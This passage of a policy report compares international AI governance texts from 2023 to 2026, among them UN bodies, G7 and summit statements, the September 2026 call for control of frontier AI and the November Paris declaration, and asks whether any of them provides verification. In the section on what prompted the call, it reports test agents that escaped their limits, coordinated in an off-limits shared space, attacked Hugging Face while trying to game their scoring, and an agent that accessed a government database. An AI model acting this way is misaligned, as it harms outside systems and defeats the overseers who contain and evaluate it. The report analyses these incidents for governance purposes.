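The UN texts involve more countries and created institutions. Under the Global Digital Compact, the new scientific panel would produce "evidence-based impact, risk and opportunity assessments". In August 2025, the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 by consensus, setting the terms for the panel and the Global Dialogue.

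The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, whose task is to synthesise existing research in an annual report that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe it. The panel has no right to see a model or demand a company's records, so it has to work mostly from what developers and other researchers choose to publish. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the panel's remit lasts three years. They also report that its co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, left policy recommendations out of the preliminary report of July 2026 because they thought these would politicise the panel's evidence.

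The panel nevertheless documented the gap that an inspectorate would be meant to fill. A delegate of the Universal Postal Union, the UN's postal agency, told the safety session in Geneva that, according to the panel's report, most states depend on systems they "can neither inspect nor audit". Bilge Demirköz, a panel member, said that the panel had documented 40 governance models and ethical guidelines, but that hardly anyone had tested them, and that those who had were the companies that develop the technology.

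Under the resolution, the Dialogue is a meeting of up to two days a year, according to Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance officially launched*. The United Nations lists seven subjects that the Assembly assigned to the Dialogue, including safe and trustworthy systems, the compatibility of countries' rules, human rights and open-source software. None of the seven is verification or inspection.

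Some of the wording in these texts can be mistaken for a reference to inspection. The phrase "robust human oversight of artificial intelligence systems" means people supervising machines, and helping developing countries to "facilitate access to AI applications" means letting them use AI. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis on the blog of the European Journal of International Law, identifies this kind of access as the one recurring theme in Geneva that could deliver commitments. Such access need not include any information about how a model behaved in its developer's tests.

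The same ambiguity arose at the G7 summit in Évian, France, in June 2026. Leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to give other countries access to advanced American models, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). This access was for customers, and it had become urgent because the Trump administration had barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models the week before, as WGAU Radio reported.

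Évian was the first G7 summit at which the heads of several leading AI companies joined the leaders for a working session. In the G7's *Leaders' statement for a more balanced durable resilient growth* (2026), the leaders asked finance ministers and central bankers to "further discuss" AI's opportunities and risks, and the group's cyber experts to "enhance information sharing and identify best practices". Neither request involved checking the companies' models. Sam Altman of OpenAI went further, telling the summit that countries needed an "international forum" to draw up guardrails. Tanner and colleagues found that none of the nine declarations the leaders adopted referred to the Hiroshima process, although its reporting framework had been updated a month earlier.

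The table lists the texts by date, with answers to four questions about each. Words in quotation marks come from the texts.

| Text | Institution named | Verification | Who may see a model or site | Who is bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G7 Hiroshima code, October 2023 | None with powers; the OECD later ran the reporting framework | "monitoring tools and mechanisms", which became a questionnaire | Outside testers, if the developer invites them | Nobody |
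| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | None with powers | None; "context-appropriate transparency and accountability" | Nobody by right | Nobody |
| Seoul Declaration and ministerial statement, May 2024 | National institutes, "including supervisory bodies" | None at international level | Whoever national arrangements allow | Nobody |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, May 2024 | None | Companies explain "how, if at all," outsiders take part | "trusted actors, including their respective home governments" receive information | Sixteen companies, by their own promise |
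| Global Digital Compact, September 2024 | Scientific panel and Global Dialogue | None; "evidence-based impact, risk and opportunity assessments" | Nobody | No state or company in law |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | None for oversight | None; signatories "note the voluntary commitments" | Nobody | Nobody |
| General Assembly resolution 79/325, August 2025 | Scientific panel and Global Dialogue | None; "robust human oversight" concerns the running of AI systems | Nobody; "access" means use | The UN, which must run the two bodies |
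| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | Trusted AI Commons, a collection of tools | None | Nobody by right | Nobody |
| G7 Évian economic statement, June 2026 | Existing G7 cyber expert group | None; "enhance information sharing" | Nobody | Nobody |
| Convergences at the Geneva Dialogue, July 2026 | The UN, as "a distinctive convening platform" | None | Nobody | Nobody |

Governments negotiated one binding treaty on AI in these years, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention, which opened for signature in Vilnius in September 2024. Lithuania promoted it in Geneva as a major milestone. The convention covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Like the voluntary texts, it leaves the checking to governments themselves, requiring each party to have its own oversight mechanism and to report to the other parties.

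### Did anyone ask for more?

Negotiators write summit statements in private, and the signed versions do not record what they removed, so readers cannot tell from the final wording whether a government proposed inspectors in a draft for Bletchley or Paris and then dropped the idea.

The Geneva Dialogue is a better test because governments spoke in public before the co-chairs summed up. Delegations came from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. During the safety session on 7 July, ten governments spoke from the floor, and others spoke as panellists or chaired. None of them asked for an international agency with a right to inspect, but several wanted more than any of the agreed texts contained.

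Costa Rica's representative, who co-chaired the session, said the world did not need more AI principles but "a common way to prove they're being implemented". Her country wanted governments to agree on shared terms, comparable risk categories and compatible incident reports before the 2027 Dialogue, and to start working towards mutual recognition of tests, audits and certificates. Countries would then accept the results of each other's checks, which could provide working verification without international inspectors. For frontier models, though, this would depend on somebody in the United States or China carrying out the checks and sharing the results.

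Pakistan, which does not build frontier models, proposed shared tools, pooled expertise and rules made under the UN. Without help, its delegate said, developing countries would have to accept assurances of safety "they have no means to verify for themselves". The proposals would give a government the skill to test a model, but no way to obtain one from an unwilling developer.

Latvia wanted "practical verifiability" and independent testing of high-risk applications throughout their life cycle. France said governments must collectively tackle the independent evaluation of models before their release. This would have been a significant step, but France did not specify who would evaluate the models or whether a developer could refuse. Brazil supported independent auditing but defended every state's right to its own regulatory regime. An adviser to the United Arab Emirates' foreign ministry also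 wanted commitments that were "verifiable and not just declared in statements", and named sovereignty as perhaps the most important principle. Bangladesh called for a framework combining binding legal obligations with ethical standards, but did not say who would enforce it.

Other middle powers were content with what already existed. Japan recommended the Hiroshima process. Australia wanted to build on existing international work "rather than creating frameworks from scratch". Britain's minister, Seema Malhotra, described the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation methods and its cooperation with similar institutes abroad.

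A search of the transcript for "verification" would overstate the demand for inspection. One of the speakers who used the word most, World Meteorological Organization head Celeste Saulo, was explaining how forecasters compare their predictions with the weather that follows. EJIL: Talk! reached a similar conclusion from the written statements, in which participants often called for coordination but offered "very little" on a forum that could stop AI development from becoming a risk to peace or security.

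The consultations before the meeting suggest one reason. They drew more than 1,500 written submissions, and governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, according to Tanner and colleagues. Most other groups ranked safety first. Civil society organisations wanted the co-chairs' summary to include red lines, such as bans on social scoring and on AI that worsens chemical, biological or nuclear threats, according to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*.

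The co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, published their summary on 8 September. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas where they saw convergence: AI's promise and its wide-ranging implications, the divides between countries, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for cooperation. Independent evaluation, auditing and binding obligations all came up in the safety session, but none is on that list. The full summary runs to 18 pages, so these ideas may well appear elsewhere in it as the views of some participants. Still, this is the clearest case in the period of stronger language failing to become common ground, and even that language did not go as far as inspection.

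The fourth convergence was that "no single government, company or institution can govern AI alone". Signatories of the November Paris declaration later wrote similarly that no state, company or international organisation "can solely manage all these risks" (Dutch government, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). A government can sign such a statement whether it wants an inspectorate or hopes to avoid one. The September call came between the two texts, and its signatories wanted mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026).

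The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its co-chairs are supposed to work towards "common understandings", which is harder than listing convergences. Joris de Mooij argues in the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) that universal membership gives the forum its legitimacy but also makes it difficult for countries to get beyond the lowest common denominator. Countries have little time to do so, because the Assembly has so far mandated no Dialogue after the New York meeting.

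## What does the September 2026 call ask for, and who signed it?

Norway and Finland launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (Office of the President of Finland, 2026) on 21 September 2026, as leaders gathered in New York for the UN General Assembly. Twenty countries and the European Commission signed it. The signatories make one request to companies, one to governments and regional organisations, and one to UN member states, whom they urge to "explore creating an international institution" able to "enable verification". Thirteen days earlier, the Geneva co-chairs had left verification off their list of convergences.

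### What prompted it

The signatories wrote that AI systems had recently been "circumventing testing safeguards, exploiting vulnerabilities and gaining unauthorized access to real-world systems". They named no company, but one prominent case was an attack in July on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026) describes what happened. OpenAI was running internal cybersecurity tests on AI agents, which are systems that use software tools to pursue a goal over many steps. The company had left off some of the protections used in its public products so that it could measure what the models could do. The agents got past their limits and into other systems. They were meant to work separately, but they began exchanging messages in a shared space that was off-limits to them.

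Researchers at METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, found that about 1,200 agents joined this exchange and about 700 took part in the attack. The agents had been looking for ways to fool the test's automatic scoring instead of completing their tasks. The researchers concluded that the attack was mainly a way to learn how the scoring worked. They cautioned that they had studied a limited period and could not identify everything the agents did.

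OpenAI stopped the tests on 19 July after a security alert, established the link to Hugging Face on 20 July and made it public a day later. That was quick, but the developer itself traced the attack and decided when to disclose it. A government with no frontier developer of its own would depend on a foreign developer in the same way if its systems were the target.

Anthropic also disclosed in July that its models had acted on their own. On 16 September OpenAI published six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour by its models, according to AsiaOne's *AI holds huge promise, but humans must stay in control* (2026).

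Støre, the Norwegian prime minister, was at least as struck by what people inside the companies were saying. Evan Hubinger, who leads a research team at Anthropic, had written on X that AI had a more than 10 percent chance of killing everyone within a decade. More than a thousand AI workers in the United States had signed an appeal for a slower pace, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had all issued warnings. Støre remarked that governments would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of their products. He was already in close contact with colleagues abroad about a political response, according to Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026), published on 16 September.

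The plan for a joint appeal came from a dinner of European leaders in Rovaniemi, in northern Finland, about a week before the launch. The dinner was about the Arctic, but Støre and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, agreed there to lead an initiative on AI. A week of telephone calls followed. Støre spoke to Guterres, who welcomed the idea, and travelled to Canada the day before the launch to discuss it with Prime Minister Mark Carney. Digi.no's *Norge tar initiativ til internasjonal KI-kontroll* (2026) gives Støre's account of these contacts. The very short time for negotiating a text among twenty governments may help to explain why so much of it is open to interpretation.

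### What companies and governments should do

The signatories want companies to develop transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation". They also want qualified evaluators to get "sufficient access to assess risks".

The request for "mandatory" testing is directed at companies and concerns protocols they would write themselves. A company could require its staff to carry out the testing, then drop the rule the following year. A government could also read the sentence as a reason to legislate, although the signatories do not promise to do so. They also do not say who would grant the access. Without a law compelling access, evaluation would depend on the developer's consent.

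"Sufficient" is just as open to interpretation. An evaluator might question the finished model through the same interface as a customer, or might also get the model's weights, a version without its usual protections, and the developer's internal records. The researchers who reconstructed the Hugging Face attack needed evidence of what hundreds of agents had done and how they had communicated, which they could not have got from a public chatbot. The signatories do not say whether the evaluator or the company would decide how much access is enough, or who would certify an evaluator as "qualified".

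The "pre-deployment" limit fits poorly with the incident that prompted the call. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in the developer's own tests, not running in a released product. A duty to test before release would have come too late, or would have required more tests of the kind that went wrong. Evaluators would need to examine how a company contains its models during development as well as the model it intends to sell.

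The call asks governments and regional organisations to coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and ensure that countries in every region have access to "scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation". This would give countries the means to judge a model, or someone else's judgement of it, but not the right to examine the model itself. The call does not define a serious incident or set a deadline for reporting one. Governments can share only what they know, so the scheme would also depend on national laws or agreements that require developers to report incidents to them.

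On 23 September, two days after the call's launch, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government health statistics database, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The incident became public too late to have prompted the call, but it shows why a country that builds no frontier models would want incident reports from countries that do.

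### What "enable verification" leaves open

Of the call's requests, the one to UN member states comes closest to the idea of an IAEA-style body. The call asks them to build on "existing international mechanisms" and explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". A capability threshold is a level of AI ability, agreed in advance, at which extra duties or consultations begin.

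A government could meet the call to "explore creating" an institution by commissioning a study and then deciding against one. The call also refers to existing mechanisms, so governments that would rather give more work to existing bodies can support it too. Australia, which had argued for that approach in Geneva in July, signed the call.

The call does not settle who would inspect, because it asks for an institution that enables verification, not necessarily one that does the checking itself. Such an institution might write test methods, train evaluators or accredit national AI security institutes, and leave the checking to them. It might also host inspectors.

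The phrase has no object, so it also leaves open what rule they would check. The most natural reading is that the institution would set standards and somebody would then verify that companies or states meet them. Stubb read it that way in a Finnish-language press release, the Office of the President of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), where he encouraged UN members to act so that the world would have international bodies able to set standards and monitor their verification. He specified what would be verified and used much firmer language than "explore creating". But the leaders of the other countries signed the English text, and its wording would also cover checking test results without any rule about what those results should be.

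The signatories attach no consequence to breaking a standard, whereas the IAEA's Board has prescribed steps to take after a breach. Under the signatories' proposal, states would meet only if a model crossed a capability threshold. A company could cross one without breaking any rule, by building a more capable model. If it broke a safety standard with a model well below the threshold, states would not have to meet. The arrangement would therefore work more as an early warning than as enforcement. Somebody would still have to establish that a model had crossed the threshold, and the developer would normally know first.

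Nothing in the call gives inspectors a right of entry or commits governments to opening the companies on their territory. The exploration that the signatories want could still lead to an institution with a strong statute, but it could also lead to a secretariat that publishes guidance.

Several press reports filled in details the call left open. Stanciuc wrote that the new body would "verify compliance", which assumes that the body itself would do the verifying and that there is something to comply with. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) described the leaders as seeking a "UN-backed body", and its headline did not mention exploring one.

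The Norwegian broadcaster NRK published a more consequential error. A fact box credited to the news agency NTB in *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ* (Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen, 2026) describes an institution that could summon states that cross the limits. In the English text, states meet when a threshold is crossed, and no state is accused of anything. The Norwegian word "kontroll", which appeared in many of the headlines, may have added to the confusion in Norway because it can mean either keeping something under control or inspecting it.

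### Who signed

The original list has 22 names from twenty countries and the European Commission.

| Region | Original signatories, 21 September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Nordic countries | Norway, Finland (president and prime minister), Denmark, Iceland |
| Rest of Europe | Germany, Spain, the Netherlands, Ireland, Estonia, Latvia, Moldova, and the President of the European Commission |
| Turkey and the Gulf | Turkey, Bahrain, United Arab Emirates |
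| Central Asia | Kazakhstan |
| Africa | Kenya, South Africa |
| Asia-Pacific | Australia, Singapore |
| North America | Canada |

Press counts of the signatory countries differed from the start, with Stanciuc counting 21 and others 22. The difference is probably due to Finland's two signatures and that of Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president. A president or head of government signed for most countries, but foreign ministers signed for Turkey, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates.

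More than half of the signatory countries are European, but the list is not limited to rich democracies. Two of the signatories, Latvia and the United Arab Emirates, had already spoken in Geneva in favor of verifiable commitments. No country in Latin America or South Asia was an original signatory, not even Costa Rica or Pakistan, which had made two of the fullest arguments in Geneva for some form of verification.

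The signatories left the statement open for other leaders to endorse. France endorsed it on 23 September, and by 25 September the Norwegian government's list had grown to 26 countries plus the Commission, as Perspektif reported. The United States, China, Britain, Italy and Poland were still not on it. Von der Leyen's signature does not commit the EU's member states, only eight of which were on the original list.

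### How the signatories explained themselves

Støre spoke most directly about nuclear inspection, but only in passing. In the interview published on the day of the launch, he told NTB that the call had two main points. Companies must have routines for internal control and "internal inspection", and must be able to stop dangerous developments and raise the alarm. Countries must cooperate on common standards, openness and the reporting of serious incidents. His summary left out the new institution, and the inspectors he mentioned would work for the companies.

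He mentioned the IAEA when the conversation turned to the United States and China. He said both were deeply uneasy about AI's destructive potential. He compared AI to nuclear technology, which can produce power or be a dangerous weapon. That, he said, was why the world had the NPT and the IAEA, whose control mechanisms make nuclear technology safer.

The IAEA's Statute actually came first, more than a decade before the treaty. That order is more encouraging for Støre's project than the reverse, because governments founded the agency before most of them had any duty to let its inspectors in. But he did not propose giving an AI body the IAEA's powers. When asked who should take the matter forward, he declined to choose between the UN and a more regional arrangement.

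Stubb said the options were to compete, cooperate or slow development, and that cooperation was the best. Støre put more emphasis on pace, saying in the Finnish release that the most advanced models must develop at a pace that lets people keep control of them. In the text, the two sponsors avoided this difference by expressing concern about the pace of development without asking anyone to slow down.

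Albanese went beyond the call in wanting the United States and China to agree on a global pact similar to the NPT, with rules to ensure that humans "remain in control", according to Information Age's *Albanese backs global push for tighter AI safeguards* (2026). He also argued that middle-sized countries should have more say in the response to AI. At the time, he was campaigning for an Australian seat on the Security Council.

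The NPT is an odd model for such a pact, because it exempts the leading powers from compulsory inspection. At a UN event on protecting children, Albanese listed the risks as child exploitation, help with biological weapons and loss of control over AI systems. His remarks quoted in AAP News' *'Wait and see': PM unfazed by Trump call to let AI rip* do not mention inspectors. When Donald Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, Albanese replied that Australia and its partners had taken a strong position and would see what Trump's meeting with Xi Jinping produced.

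Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, gave a shorter explanation in a social media post. He wrote that AI must always remain under human control and oversight, and that safeguards need international cooperation because AI's risks cross borders. He wanted "practical ways to build common ground and bring more countries along". He emphasized how many countries take part and did not mention verification.

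The positions of the leaders from Africa and the Gulf are less clear. William Ruto of Kenya was due to co-chair a discussion with Stubb in New York on the use of AI, according to a 10 September release from the Office of the President of Finland, *President Stubb to attend the UN General Assembly in New York* (2026). The two presidents were therefore working together on AI before the Rovaniemi dinner, though on a broader subject than the control of frontier models. The best guide to the United Arab Emirates' view is its position in Geneva, where it wanted both verifiable commitments and respect for sovereignty. It might welcome an institution that enables verification but object to one that sends inspectors.

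Carney's actions show his support more clearly than anything he said about inspection. He received Støre the day before the launch, signed the call, and in November published another joint declaration, discussed below.

Emmanuel Macron made the most explicit remark about outside scrutiny in his General Assembly speech on 22 September, the day before France endorsed the call. He said that countries must become able to audit AI models themselves and stop relying on "a handful of private actors". Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports that he wanted each region to have its own computing power and models, and to be able to independently scrutinise the systems it uses. The auditors would presumably be French or European, and his argument does not depend on an international agency.

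### Is it too weak?

The best argument for the call is that its vagueness made agreement possible. Governments as different as Germany, Turkey, Kenya and Singapore endorsed an international institution and verification in the same sentence, which none of the summit texts since 2023 had achieved. Several of them would probably not have signed a demand for compulsory inspection. The IAEA also acquired its wider duties only later. An inspectorate founded in 2026 would have had few agreed standards to check against, so it makes sense to ask for common standards and better testing at the same time as an institution.

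Campaigners had less patience. In Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, responded to the whole week of speeches at the UN. He called the appeals for pacing, coordination and capacity-building welcome but said the urgency of the situation required practical solutions. He wanted every country to:

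- license AI systems, so that companies must guarantee safety before they develop a system and again before they release it
- make companies liable for harm, and executives criminally liable if the harm is significant
- halt the most dangerous developments, in particular AI that improves itself
- shut out of its market any company that cannot meet basic safety requirements

Mark Brakel, the institute's policy director, responded to the call on 28 September. His response ran under a headline about the need for immediate pressure on companies to limit self-improving AI, which the call does not mention.

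Each measure on Aguirre's list could begin in national law, and none needs a new UN institution. Yet the signatories ask companies to submit to testing without promising to require it themselves, even though each controls access to its own market. No developer would want to lose Germany, Spain, Canada, Australia and the other signatories together as customers.

On the evening of the launch, an NRK interviewer asked Norway's digitalisation minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, what an appeal changes. He conceded that the question was fair, but said Norway had little choice except to use all its diplomatic and political tools when a few companies in a few countries lead the most advanced research. Asked about Trump's opposition to regulation, Støre said that one cannot begin by giving up.

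These are good reasons to attempt diplomacy, but they don't explain why governments should wait for it before using their own laws. A small country acting alone would have a further excuse, since a developer might withdraw its model and leave the country's businesses and hospitals worse off. The signatories had this kind of loss in mind when they insisted that oversight should not widen the gap in access to AI's benefits. The excuse is weaker for a group that includes several large economies. The criticism is therefore most persuasive about the request to companies, which the signatories could have accompanied with a promise to legislate. It is weaker against the request for an institution, because no middle power can create one that covers American and Chinese laboratories without those countries' consent.

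### What has happened since

According to the Center on International Cooperation, 128 of the 194 statements in that year's General Assembly debate mentioned AI, up from five statements four years earlier. On 22 September Guterres asked for a risk-management framework, and in November he set a one-year deadline for it. The framework could be created with or without the institution that the signatories wanted to explore.

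The next day France, which held the Security Council's presidency, convened the Council's first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face briefed the members. According to Aguirre's summary, they called for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. These proposals overlap closely with what the September signatories asked of governments, but do not include an inspectorate.

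Støre had hoped for progress in the G7, where he understood France was working on ideas for taking the matter further. He pointed out that if the G7 agreed, the United States would be on board. The G7 would be a quicker route than the UN, but most of the September signatories are not members and would have to accept terms that others had negotiated.

The Norwegian government began work on a strategy for AI and AI safety. By 12 October it had met with specialists and organisations in the field, and it intended to use their advice partly to follow up on the call, according to *Norge vil bidra til KI-kontroll* (Urke, 2026).

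Finland joined the November Paris declaration, with Stubb taking part by video. *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) reports that governments, researchers and AI companies pledged in the declaration to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents. Carney's office published the text as *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026), in which the signatories affirm a "common responsibility" for building AI that is safe and widely available. The pledges take up testing and incident reporting from the September call. Because companies made them too, outsiders can hold the companies to them, but the pledge to test does not give anyone else a right to check the tests.

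Three days later Micaelsen signed a statement with Britain, which had not signed the September call. In the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the two governments undertake to explore closer cooperation on testing and evaluation between the UK AI Security Institute and its partner body, AI Norway. They also want more dialogue on making countries' approaches to AI governance compatible, and will look for ways for British and Norwegian initiatives to reinforce cooperation in international forums. They do not mention verification or a new institution, and they specify that the statement creates no legal rights or obligations. Norway may learn from Britain how to evaluate frontier models, but it will still need developers' permission to examine them before release.

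## Which middle powers held back, and what do they offer instead?

Britain, France, Japan, South Korea, India and Brazil were not on the list of signatories that the Office of the President of Finland published on 21 September 2026, the day the September call launched. France endorsed the call two days later. All six belong to the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, and their support at the launch would have given the call much more weight.

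None of the six rejected an international inspection agency in the summit, G7 or UN texts they have signed since 2023, though an official may have done so in a speech or a private meeting. Staying off the list does not necessarily mean a government opposes the idea, since it might dislike one clause, want to protect another negotiation, or need more than a week to decide. The clearest refusal from a country outside the two leading AI powers came from Russia, which told the Security Council in 2023 that it opposed supranational oversight bodies for AI.

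The table shows where each of the six stood and the approach it has promoted or hosted.

| Country | September call | November Paris declaration | Main alternative to an inspection agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Not on the list by 25 September | Signed | A G20 agreement on common standards |
| France | Endorsed on 23 September | Signed | Audits by countries themselves, and joint work with developers |
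| Japan | Not an original signatory | Signed | Company reports under the Hiroshima process |
| South Korea | Not an original signatory | Not listed | Company commitments and a network of testing institutes |
| India | Not an original signatory | Not listed | Voluntary measures and shared testing tools |
| Brazil | Not an original signatory | Not listed | Independent auditing under each state's own rules |

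### Britain's plan for the G20

Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July 2026, has presented Britain as an honest broker for a global AI agreement, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*. In his first speech to the UN General Assembly, on 22 September, he argued that elected governments must take the fundamental decisions about AI. He wanted to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to agree on a single set of global principles and standards. A few hours earlier, Donald Trump had told the assembly that the United States rejected any global scheme to control AI. Burnham also announced an AI defence partnership with Washington, as Stan (2026) reports in *'Rise to this moment'*.

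Britain did not sign the September call, perhaps because a broker has to stay on speaking terms with everyone. The United States was already planning to press G20 members not to create new AI oversight bodies, according to Stan (2026) in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*. Britain also had its own relations with Washington to protect. Days before Burnham took office, British diplomats had tried to reassure Trump's officials that he would not target American technology companies, according to PoliticsHome's *UK Diplomats Sought To Reassure US Over Tech Policy* (2026). Signing might have put those relations at risk, though none of this proves why Britain held back.

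Burnham set out his alternative on 30 November before the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. He warned that AI companies might be approaching a point at which AI could improve itself with little or no human involvement. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four "guardrails" on which he wants urgent international agreement:

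- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents, so that governments and the public know about them.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good ends, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

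The third guardrail comes closest to verification. If developers had agreed on how to manage a risk, experts could check whether they were keeping to the agreement. But Burnham did not specify who would appoint the experts or whether a developer could turn them away. The second would be fairly easy to turn into a rule that defines an incident and sets a deadline for reporting it. The fourth is mostly an aspiration, although its aim of keeping models away from bad actors could lead to security requirements that an inspector could check.

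The first guardrail is the most important and the hardest to check. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, told Burnham that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). An inspector could therefore confirm that a company had followed the best available method and still not know whether people could control the model.

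Burnham hopes to turn the four guardrails into a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), he is aiming for agreement at the G20 summit in November 2027, but acknowledged that governments might have to start introducing safeguards sooner because the technology is moving so fast. He has not proposed an inspection agency as part of the compact.

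The AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the G20 leaders meet in Miami in December 2026. Burnham has also offered the institute's expertise to other countries and to companies that want an independent evaluation of their models. How useful the standards are to an inspector will depend on how precise they are. A standard that specified a test, the conditions for running it and the records to keep would give an inspector much more to work with than one that said only "manage the risk of loss of control".

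Burnham's model for the compact is Gordon Brown, the last British prime minister to chair the G20, who brought governments together to strengthen financial regulation after the 2008 crisis, according to ENIKOS's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of a Politico analysis. At their London summit in 2009, the G20 leaders set up the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national regulators and agrees on standards but cannot compel its members to follow them. A similar body for AI would be much weaker than the IAEA. Brown could also rely on bank supervisors who already had legal powers to demand records from banks, while most governments have no equivalent powers for frontier AI.

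Britain has not yet passed a dedicated AI law. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for one in September, with stronger independent oversight and greater transparency. The government replied on 20 November, emphasising the role of existing regulators. Burnham told MPs that common international principles should come before further national legislation, and his government has given no timetable for an AI bill. But a G20 agreement would need national laws to bind a company. If every government waits for the compact before legislating, the experts in Burnham's third guardrail will have to keep asking developers for permission.

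Britain's statement with Norway on 12 November takes the same cooperative approach on a smaller scale. Much of the Cabinet Office's list covers other subjects, including computing hardware, defence and quantum technology. The two countries' institutes would also exchange knowledge about what advanced systems can do, but a developer that gives British testers access may not want them to share their findings.

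According to ENIKOS, the obstacles to the compact as of 4 December included American reservations, China's ambitions, disagreements inside the British government and a tight timetable. In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, an article for the London think tank Chatham House, Krasodomski (2026) argues that Britain can lead on global guardrails but needs support from the United States and China. The G20 includes both, along with all six countries discussed here. But its members decide by consensus, so the countries with the most frontier AI to inspect could insist on the weakest wording.

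### France and the November Paris declaration

France joined the September call on 23 September, the day it convened the Security Council to discuss AI safety, and has therefore endorsed exploring an international institution that could enable verification. Before then, Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* had correctly noted in its headline that France had not signed, and Stanciuc still correctly counted it among the missing AI powers on 22 September.

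President Emmanuel Macron had been asking for international rules since at least the G7 summit in June. He wanted to keep advanced systems away from authoritarian regimes and from individuals who might threaten digital security or society. According to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Macron*, a Norwegian news agency report, he announced that several democratic powers would start building a platform for common AI standards, but did not name them. In September he added that countries should be able to audit models themselves. France is pursuing several routes, and only the September call involves a new institution at the UN.

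On 9 November, nine governments and nine companies signed a declaration in Paris. France published it as the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), while the Dutch and Canadian governments used other titles. It is a separate text from both the September call and the statement from the Paris summit of February 2025. The Dutch government lists the signatories:

| Governments | Companies |
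|---|---|
| Bahrain | Anthropic |
| Canada | Black Forest Labs |
| Finland | Cohere |
| France | Domyn |
| Japan | Hugging Face |
| Netherlands | Microsoft |
| Norway | Mistral AI |
| Sierra Leone | OpenAI |
| United Kingdom | Synthesia |

Google, Meta, Amazon, Elon Musk's xAI and all Chinese developers are missing. Google's absence is striking because its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, is based in London, and Burnham consulted its chairman, Demis Hassabis, about AI risks later that month. Only five of the twenty countries that launched the September call signed in Paris. Germany, Spain, Australia and Singapore were among those that did not.

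The signatories' main commitments were to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, to hold everyone involved in AI responsible according to their role, and to share information about incidents and early warnings. The framework would give particular attention to loss of control and to misuse, for example in cyberattacks or biological weapons. The signatories also agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository that could hold test methods and results.

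Compared with the September call, the signatories were firmer about some company duties and much vaguer about a new institution.

| Subject | September call | November Paris declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | UN members should explore an institution able to "enable verification" | Verification is one of four areas that urgently need "tangible and immediate results" |
| Outside evaluation | Qualified evaluators should have "sufficient access to assess risks" | Developers support it "where appropriate", in line with "existing practices and arrangements" |
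| New international body | One that could set standards and convene states | "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help, and what its scope could be" |
| Trigger for international action | Models crossing capability thresholds | No threshold; signatories recognise the value of sharing warning signs of serious harm |
| Shutdown | Not mentioned | Developers commit to ways of shutting down models within their control |

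The signatories kept the word "verification" but did not say who would verify what. Their Paris wording on outside evaluation is weaker than September's. The September phrase "sufficient access" lets an evaluator argue that a company has not shown them enough. The Paris wording qualifies the duty twice with "appropriate" and ties it to arrangements companies already have, so a developer could decline a new request by saying it went beyond existing practice.

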